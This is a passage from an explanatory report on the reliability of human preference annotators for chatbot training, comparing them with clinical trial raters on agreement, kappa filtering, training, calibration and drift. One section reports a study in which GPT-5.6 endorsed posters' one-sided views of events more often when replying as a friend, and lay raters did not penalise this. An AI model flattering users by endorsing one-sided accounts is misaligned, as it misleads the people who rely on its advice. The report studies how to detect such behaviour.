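| Stiennon and colleagues: annotators and researchers, training data | 73% | 0.46 |
| Same project: annotators with each other, training data | 72% | 0.44 |
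| Same project: researchers with each other, selected pairs | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: screened annotators with each other | 73% | 0.45 |
| Same project: unscreened annotators with each other | 77% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues: crowd workers and researchers | 63% | 0.26 |

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of annotators from the same companies without a screening test, to see whether people outside the training group would also like the model. The unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did, by more than sampling error would explain. The screen may still have been useful. If the two groups judged different responses, that may explain the gap. OpenAI had also screened partly for skill with sensitive material, which may have little to do with agreement on ordinary requests.

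Anthropic's low figure also has several possible causes. Its workers chose between replies to requests they had written themselves, so they knew what they had wanted, while a researcher reading the conversation later had to guess. The researchers' choice is therefore not obviously the better reference.

Agreement also depends heavily on how hard the pairs are to compare. In the summary project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers' agreement with each other covered a similar range, but was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have alerted them to things they had missed, and may also have persuaded some to adopt a colleague's taste.

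Agreement rates alone can't show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. If every pair had a right answer and everyone independently got 17% of pairs wrong, two people would agree 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators would match a researcher's choice 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found very similar rates. Taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

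But the predicted figures would be the same if nobody made mistakes and, on every pair, 17% of people preferred the summary that the other 83% rejected.

For Llama 2, Meta published agreement figures for the people who evaluated the finished models, but not for the 1.4 million comparisons it collected to train its reward models. Three annotators judged each pair of responses in the evaluation. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was lower when the two models were about equally good.

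### Checks during the work

Most pairs in the summary project got only one label, because the researchers wanted to label as many pairs as possible. For some check on quality, they drew 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. They showed annotators the cases where they had disagreed, held office hours, and sometimes went through difficult pairs on a video call. They dismissed the lowest performers.

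They also watched for rater drift. Most batches included comparisons between summaries written by Reddit users and summaries from the same early model. If annotators began to choose the human summaries more or less often, their standards had probably changed. The share stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the group as a whole did not drift, although two annotators who drifted in opposite directions would have cancelled each other out.

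Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels from workers with poor agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. The flip formula predicts this if the mistakes are random, because even an error-prone annotator's labels then carry some information.

### NVIDIA's HelpSteer data

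According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, the largest recent human preference datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. For the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 US-based annotators hired through Scale AI scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. One annotator scored each response, and at least two people reviewed the scores.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of annotators to about 1,000 and had at least three people score each response. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people scored it. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra two.

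NVIDIA measured agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified the instructions, for example on how to judge a response when the user's request was unclear. Scale AI removed the work of annotators it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA also kept only the three closest scores for each response. These changes raised kappa to 0.706, but because they happened together, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the clearer instructions.

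NVIDIA and Scale AI then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators still disagreed widely, which raised the figure again, to 0.791. By the end, they had discarded about half of all annotations.

The final kappa for coherence was much lower, at 0.428. Nearly all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.6 out of 4, so annotators had few real differences to agree on.

### What filtering does to kappa

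*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons between the same responses. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators had to choose one response unless they considered both too bad to compare.

For each pair, NVIDIA kept the three labels closest to each other. If those three spanned more than two points, it dropped the pair. In one example from the paper, four annotators answered −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so NVIDIA dropped the pair. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. NVIDIA also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118.

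| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| Closest three labels, wide disagreements removed | 0.843 |
| Near-ties also removed | 0.878 |

The later kappa figures are poor evidence about the annotators, because removing disagreement raises kappa no matter who the annotators are. If three people chose at random among the six options for every pair, their kappa would be zero. After NVIDIA's rule removed the wide disagreements, 28% of pairs would remain, with a weighted kappa of about 0.8.

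With five random labels, every pair would pass, because at least three of the five must favour the same response and labels on the same side of the scale are never more than two points apart. An annotator pool's quality is therefore easier to judge from the kappa of 0.489 for all labels and from the share of pairs that failed the rule, which was only 10%.

Filtering may still improve the training data, since a pair that people sharply disagree about gives the reward model a weak or misleading signal. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on different datasets and tested it on RewardBench. Accuracy was 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 73.9% with Anthropic's 2022 data and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer. But the datasets also differed in other ways, including their requests and the models that wrote the responses, so the gaps don't measure the effect of better annotation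 alone.

### From general annotators to specialists

HelpSteer2's annotators were English speakers without coding expertise, so NVIDIA removed requests that were in other languages or contained code. For its next dataset, it hired people who could judge such requests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators for science and maths needed a relevant degree, those for code needed work experience in software engineering, and those for other languages had to be fluent in them.

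After filtering, the weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and maths, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general requests. The specialists agreed with each other about as much as the generalists did, but filtering pushes every group's kappa towards a similar value. To find out whether the degree or the work experience helped, NVIDIA would have needed to have specialists and generalists judge the same responses, then check their choices against known answers.

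There were so many annotators that each contributed only about 20 to 30 labels on average, based on three to five labels per comparison and excluding the comparisons that NVIDIA discarded. This limits the damage that one careless person can do but also makes that person hard to identify. An agreement rate based on 25 labels has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a person with a true rate of 73% could easily score 64% or 82%. The companies that manage annotators may have longer records from other projects.

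The long instructions settle many questions that annotators might otherwise decide by taste. Annotators score each response on five qualities and write 50 to 250 words to justify its helpfulness score. They may use a search engine but not an AI model. When they compare responses, helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity. In one example about the 2024 European football championship, a response that correctly names Spain as the winner but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right, because the user asked who won.

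NVIDIA instructs annotators to slightly prefer the shorter of two responses that seem equally good. Annotators who follow this rule will agree with each other whatever their own tastes, and the reward model may learn a mild preference for brevity that came from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also tells annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset has few judgments about whether a chatbot should answer a medical question cautiously or directly.

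The annotators' judgments also differed between parts of the data. Two companies managed the work, and the requests came from two collections of real chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat.

| Data | Company | Main source of requests | Most common judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Close to a tie |
| HelpSteer3: general, science and maths | Scale AI | WildChat | One response clearly better |
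| HelpSteer3: code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One response clearly better |
| HelpSteer3: other languages | Translated | ShareGPT | Close to a tie |

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. In clinical terms, this would be a site effect. They also suggest that the ShareGPT requests may have been easier, making the responses more alike. Neither explanation alone fits every row. Scale AI's annotators gave mostly near-ties in the 2024 dataset, and they gave strong judgments on code even though those requests came from ShareGPT. To separate the two explanations, both companies would have to judge the same responses.

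### What is public about current models

Other developers besides NVIDIA are also moving towards specialists. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though the companies had access to the strongest AI models. Lambert reports that developers have to book annotators for maths and coding weeks in advance.

He also describes a typical purchase, in which the developer and a data company agree on detailed instructions and the company delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks serve partly as calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early data. A smaller contract costs around $500,000. The default terms often forbid the developer from publishing the data, which is one reason outsiders see so little of it.

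Meta's later papers give limited detail about annotators. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of data collection, in which annotators compared responses from two different models and could then edit the one they preferred. Meta reviewed data quality, gave annotators feedback, and made the requests harder as the model improved. But *Decoding Alignment* found no figures for the number of annotators or their demographics, for Llama 2 or in Meta's follow-up work.

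*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also used AI graders to label preferences, giving them nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, with up to eight worked examples added at the end. Outsiders can't see the balance between human and AI labels. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

Clinical trials keep better records than the AI projects described here, though they don't necessarily publish them. International good clinical practice guidelines require each site to record who carried out delegated tasks, such as rating patients, and to keep evidence of their qualifications. Regulators can inspect these records. Published trial papers, however, often disclose less about reliability than the AI projects do. Very few of the antidepressant trials that Berendsen and colleagues reviewed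 reported a reliability coefficient, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all published agreement figures for their annotators.

A researcher who doubts a preference label behind a commercial chatbot usually has to rely on what the developer and its data company choose to disclose. In a clinical trial, by contrast, a regulator who doubts a HAM-D score can send an inspector to the site to find out who gave it and what training that person had.

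## Does experience make a reliable rater, or does training?

Inspectors usually find a CV and a training certificate in a rater's file. Studies of raters suggest that training on the scale matters more than years of practice, although most are small or have no untrained comparison group.

### What trials require

The drug industry had no accepted standard for choosing raters when West, Daniel and colleagues published *Consensus Recommendations on Rater Training and Certification* (2014). They wrote it for a committee of the CNS Summit, an industry forum on drugs for the central nervous system, including psychiatric drugs. For a trial's most important scales, they recommend roughly these steps:

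1. Before the trial, the sponsor sets a minimum level of experience, both with the scale and with the kind of patient in the trial.
2. Raters learn the purpose of the scale, the rules for using it and how to score its items.
3. Trainers assess how raters interview, through discussion and sometimes a demonstration.
4. Raters score one or more recorded interviews, and have to agree closely with their colleagues or an expert panel.
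5. A sponsor that wants a fuller check can add a mock interview.
6. Each site records who trained on which scale, when and with whom. At the end, the sponsor reports the test results and the inter-rater reliability.

Someone without the minimum experience can qualify by rating patients alongside a certified investigator until the investigator confirms in writing that the newcomer can work alone.

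The recommendations leave sponsors a lot of freedom. They set no minimum years of experience and no pass mark, and a sponsor may decide how much agreement to require after seeing the scores. Raters who have done well before can skip all the training if everyone involved agrees. The recommendations are expert opinion, and the paper's only reference is to US drug regulations. All five authors worked, or had recently worked, for companies that run or support clinical trials.

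Official guidelines are less specific. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines that drug regulators adopt. Its current guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Under E6(R3), people involved in a trial should be "qualified by education, training and experience" for their tasks. They need trial-specific training only for duties that go beyond their usual training and experience, so a psychiatrist who uses the HAM-D every week might need very little.

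Under *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, an ICH guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1998, sponsors should address reliability between and within raters when a rating scale is the main outcome. The guideline doesn't specify how high the reliability should be.

### Years of clinical experience

*Evaluating rater competency for CNS clinical trials* (Targum, 2006) compared 1,241 raters who scored taped interviews at nine training meetings. The raters used the HAM-D, an anxiety scale and a mania scale, and Targum measured how far their scores were from a set of acceptable scores. About 18% of the raters had no clinical experience with mood disorders, and one had 40 years of it.

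This was the first training session for 485 of the raters. Among them, more experienced clinicians did not score significantly better on any of the three scales. The p-values for depression (0.06) and anxiety (0.054) were close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, so experience may have helped a little on those two. For mania, the p-value was 0.66.

Raters who had attended several training sessions did better on all three scales. This was also true among the 795 raters with at least five years of clinical experience, where those who had attended five or more sessions outperformed those attending their first. This suggests that the repeat trainees' advantage didn't come simply from longer careers.

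But nobody assigned raters to five sessions at random. Poor raters may have stopped getting trial work, leaving the better ones to keep attending. The repeat trainees had also practised this particular kind of test. Scoring a tape also doesn't show how well a rater conducts an interview.

### Calibration

*Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009) describes a study in which raters conducted the interviews themselves. Thirty depressed patients each had two HAM-D interviews on the same day, with different raters. A third of the interviews went to raters who had never used the HAM-D, a third to experienced raters who had not calibrated with each other, and a third to experienced raters who had.

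The table shows how closely the raters in each group agreed. The intervals are rough estimates based on ten patients per group. The last column applies each ICC to the earlier example of a trial that would need 98 patients per group if its ratings had no error.

| Raters | ICC | Approximate 95% interval | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced and calibrated | 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.98 | 105 |
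| New to the HAM-D | 0.77 | 0.34 to 0.94 | 127 |
| Experienced, not calibrated | 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.86 | 178 |

The gap between the two experienced groups is probably too large to be chance. The better-remembered finding, that beginners beat uncalibrated veterans, is much weaker. With ten patients per group, a gap of that size could easily be luck, and each group saw different patients, which affects the ICC. If the result is real, one explanation is that beginners follow the written instructions while veterans have each developed their own habits.

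The raters also explained their scores, and independent assessors used these explanations, the transcripts and the tapes to identify the main reason for each disagreement. All four reasons have rough counterparts in preference annotation, and the last column gives invented examples of these.

| Source of disagreement | Share | In a depression interview | Between preference annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
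| Interpretation | 39% | Raters notice the same thing but give it different weight | Both see that a response omits a warning, but only one thinks the user needed it |
| Information | 30% | Raters ask different questions and get different answers | One runs the code in a response, and the other only reads it |
| Criterion | 27% | Raters apply different scoring rules | One puts accuracy ahead of helpfulness, and the other does the reverse |
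| Observation | 4% | One rater misses or forgets something the patient said | One skims a long response and misses an error near the end |

The shares would differ for preference annotators. They all read the same text, which removes the largest cause of differences in information. Missed details are probably much more common, because an annotator may spend hours reading long responses, often about unfamiliar subjects.

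The calibrated raters had significantly fewer disagreements about criteria than the other groups. This makes sense because a group can settle a scoring rule in a meeting. NVIDIA's rule of breaking ties in favour of shorter responses similarly settles a scoring question for preference annotators.

Differences of interpretation are harder to train away, especially among preference annotators. Two annotators who disagree about whether a user needed a warning may have different views about how much a chatbot should protect people. Training could get them to give the same answer, but that answer would be the developer's rather than their own.

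Developers could repeat the 2009 analysis to find out which kind of disagreement they have. NVIDIA's annotators already write a justification for each helpfulness score, so someone could sort a few hundred disagreements by cause. Clearer instructions would help if most were about criteria, but annotators might need more time to check facts if most were about information.

### Certification

Calibrating raters on taped interviews doesn't show whether they can interview a patient. In *A new approach to rater training and certification*, Kobak, Lipsitz and colleagues (2005) tested this with 46 raters in a large depression trial. Fourteen were medical doctors, seven had PhDs, and most of the others were nurses or had bachelor's degrees.

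The raters first took an online course on the HAM-D. Each then interviewed a depressed patient while a trainer observed remotely, scored the interview and gave feedback. Anyone who failed could try twice more, each time with a different trainer. The new trainer knew neither the earlier results nor which attempt this was, so they couldn't be more lenient because it was the rater's last.

Interview scores rose from 9.05 to 11.58 between the first and second attempts, and from 9.00 to 11.00 between the second and third. The trial excluded the three raters who failed all three attempts.

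The feedback may have helped, but some improvement was likely anyway. Only people who had scored badly tried again, and some of them had probably just had a bad day or a difficult patient. Kobak and colleagues had no comparison group that tried again without feedback. Allowing three attempts also makes a test much easier to pass. Someone who has a 50% chance of passing each time and learns nothing between attempts has an 88% chance of passing at least once.

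The study measured interviewing skill, which leaves open whether better interviews lead to better trial results. Most preference annotators don't interview anyone. But some talk to a chatbot and choose between its replies as they go, so their questions determine which of its strengths and weaknesses they see. Anthropic preferred workers who had interesting conversations with its model, which was loosely equivalent to assessing an interview.

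Passing a test doesn't guarantee good work afterwards. For *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), researchers hired crowdworkers to judge AI-written paragraphs. They first showed 117 workers a deliberately unambiguous example, and only 32 gave the expected answers. Five of the annotators who did the main work had scored perfectly on an hour-long test, but their agreement with the researchers' quality check then fell below a kappa of 0.40.

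The annotators may have stopped trying once they had the job. But Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, checked the quality of their work, and some of the disagreements may have been its mistakes. The real task may also have been harder than the test.

### A case where training helped little

Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm*, studied a condition in which muscles on one side of the face contract involuntarily. Six specialists watched videos of 45 patients and rated each patient on five scales. They then simplified the wording of the scales and discussed five other patients until they agreed on how to score them. Four and a half to six months after their first ratings, they rated the same videos again.

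Agreement rose on all five scales after the training. The ICC went from 0.41–0.47 to 0.53–0.63 on four of them, and from 0.65 to 0.71 on Tunc's scale, the simplest. But the confidence intervals before and after overlapped on every scale, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the training brought no significant improvement and that future studies could omit it.

That conclusion goes too far. The same specialists rated the same patients both times, and checking whether two intervals overlap ignores this and can miss a real gain. The study still doesn't show that training works. Even if the gain was real, the training might explain little of it, because the wording of the scales changed at the same time.

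Some specialists consistently gave higher scores than others. Training narrowed these differences, but the same pattern remained months later. In preference annotation, such differences matter mainly when annotators score each response separately, as in the first two HelpSteer datasets.

The study also suggests two alternatives to training. Before any training, the simplest scale had a higher ICC than the other four reached afterwards. On one scale, averaging the six specialists' untrained scores raised the ICC from 0.41 to 0.80, while training raised it only to 0.63 for a single rater. A developer that wants more reliable labels could therefore start by asking a simpler question or paying for several labels per pair.

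### Specialists who judge AI responses

Specialists disagree about AI responses too. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 simulated sessions between an AI counsellor and an AI client. Eleven had at least ten years of counselling experience. On four of the five scales, the ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26. On the fifth, which measures how well a counsellor responds when a client argues against changing, it was 0.03.

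The experts had not calibrated with each other. Kiuchi and colleagues decided against it partly because formal training in the system they adapted had taken about 40 hours in earlier studies. Even after that training, agreement on some of the system's scales was only fair. Another, more specific reason for the 0.03 is that the AI clients rarely argued against changing, so the experts had little to rate.

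The panel was more useful than its individual members. Eight to ten experts rated each session, and the average of nine ratings would have a reliability of about 0.69 to 0.76 on the first four scales, by the Spearman-Brown formula. On those scales, the panel also rated sessions clearly higher when the AI counsellor had detailed instructions, by 0.8 to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

Calibrated specialists can appear to agree far more closely than the counsellors did. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), two conference interpreters with over 15 years of experience calibrated on sample recordings before comparing human and machine interpreting. Their ICC was 0.97 for accuracy of meaning and 0.93 for language quality. But these figures come from just five human performances, and the 95% interval for language quality ran from 0.27 to 0.99. The counsellors' much lower figures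 may be due as much to the harder subject as to the lack of calibration.

What raters are asked to judge matters a great deal, even when the same specialists do the rating. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians judged 300 answers that doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had written to patients' questions. Three physicians judged each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence, using detailed written definitions.

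| What the physicians judged | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Does it mention the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 |

(These figures are Randolph's kappa, which runs high when most answers get the same rating, so they aren't directly comparable with the other kappas here.)

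A physician can usually judge whether a sentence is correct without the rest of the answer, but its relevance depends on what the other sentences cover, and spotting a missing warning requires knowing what should have been there. A medical degree doesn't remove these difficulties. Bologna and colleagues found that only four of 14 earlier studies with expert annotators had reported how well the annotators agreed, so outsiders rarely learn how common these difficulties are.

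### Specialists and ordinary users

Specialists may still notice things that ordinary users miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted on Reddit to vent or ask for advice. They looked for three behaviours: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's view of events or of who was to blame. Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults without that background rated the same 60 replies and 30 more.

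| Behaviour | Agreement between the two trained annotators | Agreement between lay raters | Clear cases that a lay majority caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

The second column is a weighted kappa and the third is an ICC; the two measures usually give similar values. "Clear cases" are those in which both trained annotators saw the behaviour. Endorsing had only 30 clear cases, and the lay majority caught 18 of them. The trained annotators found endorsing hard too, with a kappa of 0.40 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64).

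Chi and colleagues also told GPT-5.6 to write some replies as a friend and others as a therapist. It endorsed people's views more often when writing as a friend, but the lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. A reward model trained on such judgments would probably not learn to avoid endorsing people's views.

The lay raters weren't necessarily wrong about helpfulness, since ordinary users are a good source of evidence about which reply a user would find more helpful. But clinical training seems to help in judging whether a reply endorses a one-sided account of an argument. A developer worried about such endorsements would do better to ask annotators about them directly, and perhaps to hire specialists for that question, than to hope that they show up in overall preferences.

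*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap using supportive messages written by people. Three communication experts answered 21 questions about 200 conversations. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts.

The experts' agreement, like the physicians', varied with the question. They agreed well on visible behaviour, such as whether someone gave practical advice (0.77), but poorly on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person (0.29). The three experts had little training for this task, but one had earlier trained with another, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared way of thinking.

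The recipients of some messages had also rated how understood or cared for they felt. On six of nine questions, the crowdworkers matched those ratings better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the recipients and crowdworkers were both simply generous with their scores. Even so, a developer who wants users to feel understood shouldn't assume that the experts' ratings are the better target.

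### Comparing trained and untrained annotators

The empathy study also contains a rough comparison of trained and untrained crowdworkers. Eight workers had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice annotations, before answering three of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues say this did not close the gap with the experts, citing the question of whether a reply explores the other person's feelings as an example, but the full set of kappas is more encouraging.

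| Question | Trained crowdworkers and expert panel | Typical pair of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply express warmth or concern? | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Does it explore the person's feelings? | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Does it communicate understanding? | 0.37 | 0.29 |

On two of the three questions, the trained workers agreed with the panel more closely than the experts agreed with each other. On the 18 questions answered by other crowdworkers, the median kappa with the experts was only 0.26. The questions and conversations were different, so this isn't a fair test of training. It's also easier to agree with a panel's median than with one person, because the median contains less error. But the figures are no evidence that an hour of training is useless.

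Other AI researchers have trained or calibrated annotators without an untrained group for comparison. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes a procedure much like a clinical one. Three contractors separately scored the same five conversations with a voice assistant, discussed their disagreements with a moderator, and then rated 209 recordings. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), researchers recruited people with degrees and checked that they understood the task, but the annotators still agreed on the best of three responses only 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that better training might raise agreement on whether responses break specific rules, but they didn't test this.

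No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned annotators to training or no training and then compared their preferences between chatbot responses. The closest is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), in which participants compared a vehicle's paths in a simple grid game. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

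Raters can compare such paths in at least two sensible ways, by counting the points earned so far or by judging which path shows better decisions. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination could come out ahead on points despite making worse decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to learn the points rule, the decisions rule or neither, with ten people in each group. Everyone then judged 50 pairs.

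After either kind of training, people's choices fitted the rule they had learned better than the untrained group's choices did (p < 0.01). The evidence is weaker than the p-values make it look, because the statistical tests treated every judgment as independent even though each person made 50. When the researchers repeated the experiment but had people judge paths in a different game after training, only the points rule carried over. They suspect that the decisions rule was harder to apply and tired people out.

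Following the rule more closely didn't always produce better training data. In the original game, a reward model trained on the choices of people who had learned the points rule did worse than one trained on the untrained group's choices. In the second game, training people on either rule led to better reward models. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also moved people slightly towards the points rule.

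The experiment shows that training can change which rule people apply. The researchers had set the points themselves, so they could check how good the resulting reward models were. Nobody can do that for two poems, but developers could run a similar test with maths or coding problems that have known answers.

Suppose untrained annotators choose the correct response 73% of the time and training raises this to 78%. Detecting the difference would take about 1,160 labels from each group, or roughly 46 people giving 25 labels each. The number needed would be somewhat higher because one person's labels tend to resemble each other. NVIDIA used more than 6,400 annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, so a developer with that many could run the test with a small fraction of them.

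## How much do raters drift, and does recalibration bring them back?

A certification test measures a rater on one day, but the rater may work on the trial for years. A rater who scored a patient's nightly rumination as a 2 for guilt in January might score the same thing as a 1 by December without noticing. Sponsors check for this change, called rater drift, by retesting raters during the trial.

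### Changes that look like drift

Suppose a preference annotator agreed with colleagues on 75% of pairs in March and 65% in June. The annotator's standard may have changed, the developer may have rewritten the instructions, or its chatbot may have improved so much that the two responses in each pair are now hard to tell apart. Meta made its requests harder as Llama 3 improved, so a fall in agreement there might not have meant that the annotators were getting worse.

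Clinical trials can have the opposite problem, because patients usually become less alike as some recover and others don't. This raises the ICC and can hide the fact that the raters have gotten worse.

The arrival of new annotators can also look like drift. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) recruited annotators in several rounds to judge paraphrases in news interviews. Those who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer, and the paper could not determine why. The average pass rate would have fallen over time even if no individual annotator had changed.

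An anchor item is a case that a developer or sponsor repeatedly puts into the work without changing it. If raters' answers to it change, harder cases can't be the reason.

| What changed | Agreement with colleagues on new cases | Answers to anchor items |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's standard | Falls for that annotator | Change for that annotator |
| Everyone's standard, in the same direction | Stays about the same | Change for everyone |
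| The instructions | May rise or fall | Change for everyone, starting on a known date |
| The difficulty of the cases | Falls for everyone | Stay the same |

Anchor items isolate drift as long as someone records when the instructions changed. Having two people rate the same new cases is less informative, because it can't show whose ratings changed and it misses drift they share.

Anchor items have their own weakness because people remember them. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents. Formulaic phrases recurred weeks or months apart, so the author could check whether the same words had received the same analysis. The author treats the result as an upper bound on consistency across the whole collection, because repeated phrases are the easiest to analyse consistently.

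*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends that at least 5% of an annotator's work be hidden test items that look like ordinary work, and that managers regularly add new ones. Replacing the whole set at once would make it impossible to tell whether the annotator or the items had changed. A developer could replace a quarter of the set at a time and measure drift on the rest.

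A changed answer isn't always drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying. Each saw 80 items twice without being told. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The first annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times. That looks like ordinary inconsistency, because a shift in the annotator's standard would have moved most of the changes in one direction.

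The second annotator called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. The annotator labelled the batches on different days, so the change probably happened between sittings rather than gradually. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that changed answers to questions about values may also mean that people had no settled preference to begin with.

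### How far clinical raters drift

The largest reported fall in agreement between raters comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs study #394, a nine-site trial of vitamin E for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. The trial trained its raters with written guides, taped interviews and a group meeting, then kept checking them (Tracy, Adler and colleagues, 1997, *Interrater reliability issues in multicenter trials, part I*). On the main movement scale, the ICC fell from 0.87 before the trial to 0.60 at the first check during enrolment. The trial in the earlier example, which needs 98 patients per group with perfect ratings, would need 113 at an ICC of 0.87 and 163 at 0.60.

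After more training, the raters rescored the patients on "the first videotape" with an ICC of 0.84. This is close to the original 0.87, but whether it shows a recovery depends on which tape this was. If it was the tape from the failed check, the raters improved from 0.60 to 0.84 on the same patients, which is good evidence that retraining helped. If it was the tape from before the trial, the 0.87 and 0.84 came from one set of patients and the 0.60 from another.

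In that case, the raters may not have drifted. If the patients on the check tape had a standard deviation a little under half as large as those on the first tape, the ICC would fall from 0.87 to 0.60 with no change in rater error. Going back to familiar patients would raise the ICC again, with or without retraining.

*Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D* (Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues, 2011) followed 167 raters, who scored taped interviews after an online course and again 12 months later. Their ICC fell only slightly, from 0.752 to 0.730, which would add about four patients per group in the same example. But their agreement with expert ratings fell from 99.3% to 87%.

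Both results can be right. If many raters became slightly more lenient together, they would still agree with each other while moving away from the experts. Rothman and colleagues also report that the drift was concentrated in a limited part of the group, so a few raters could need retraining even when the average shows little drift.

Some of the fall may not be drift. Raters do their best work straight after a course, and the second interview may have been with a different patient who was harder to score. All five authors worked for ProPhase, a company that trains raters, so they had a commercial interest in showing that raters need retraining.

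Child mental health workers in Ontario drifted much less. In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012) had them score ten written cases at certification, after one year and after three years, using a scale of how well a child functions at home, at school and elsewhere. For the 315 workers the central team had trained, the average correlation between their total scores and the reference scores went from 0.990 to 0.989 and then 0.986. The largest dip on any single part of the scale, from 0.953 to 0.885 for behaviour, had almost disappeared by the third year.

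These figures probably make the workers look steadier than they were:

- Only 193 of the 315 took the three-year test, and those who had stopped caring about the scale may have been less likely to take it.
- A correlation ignores a constant shift, so a worker who began scoring every child ten points higher would still get a perfect result.
- The written cases had already sorted out the relevant facts. Barwick and colleagues cite earlier work in which reliability on this scale was 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for real case data.

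The one-year test was also a refresher, so the study can't show what happens to raters nobody checks. Barwick and colleagues belonged to the team that ran the training. They concluded that workers could recertify less often, which would have saved the team money.

Regular checks may be part of the reason for this stability. *Training and quality assurance with the structured clinical interview for DSM-IV* (Ventura, Liberman and colleagues, 1998) describes a programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, for people who conduct a standard diagnostic interview. Experienced clinicians did better overall than beginners, but both groups reached high reliability and kept it. The groups did not differ significantly at the first check after training.

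A later paper, *Examining the Impact of Ongoing Assessment Feedback on Site Rater Performance* (Baldwin, Avrumson and colleagues, 2015), describes this result differently. It cites Ventura's work as evidence that agreement fell at the twice-yearly checks. A small fall from a very high level would fit both descriptions, but it would be weak evidence of widespread drift.

### Does feedback work?

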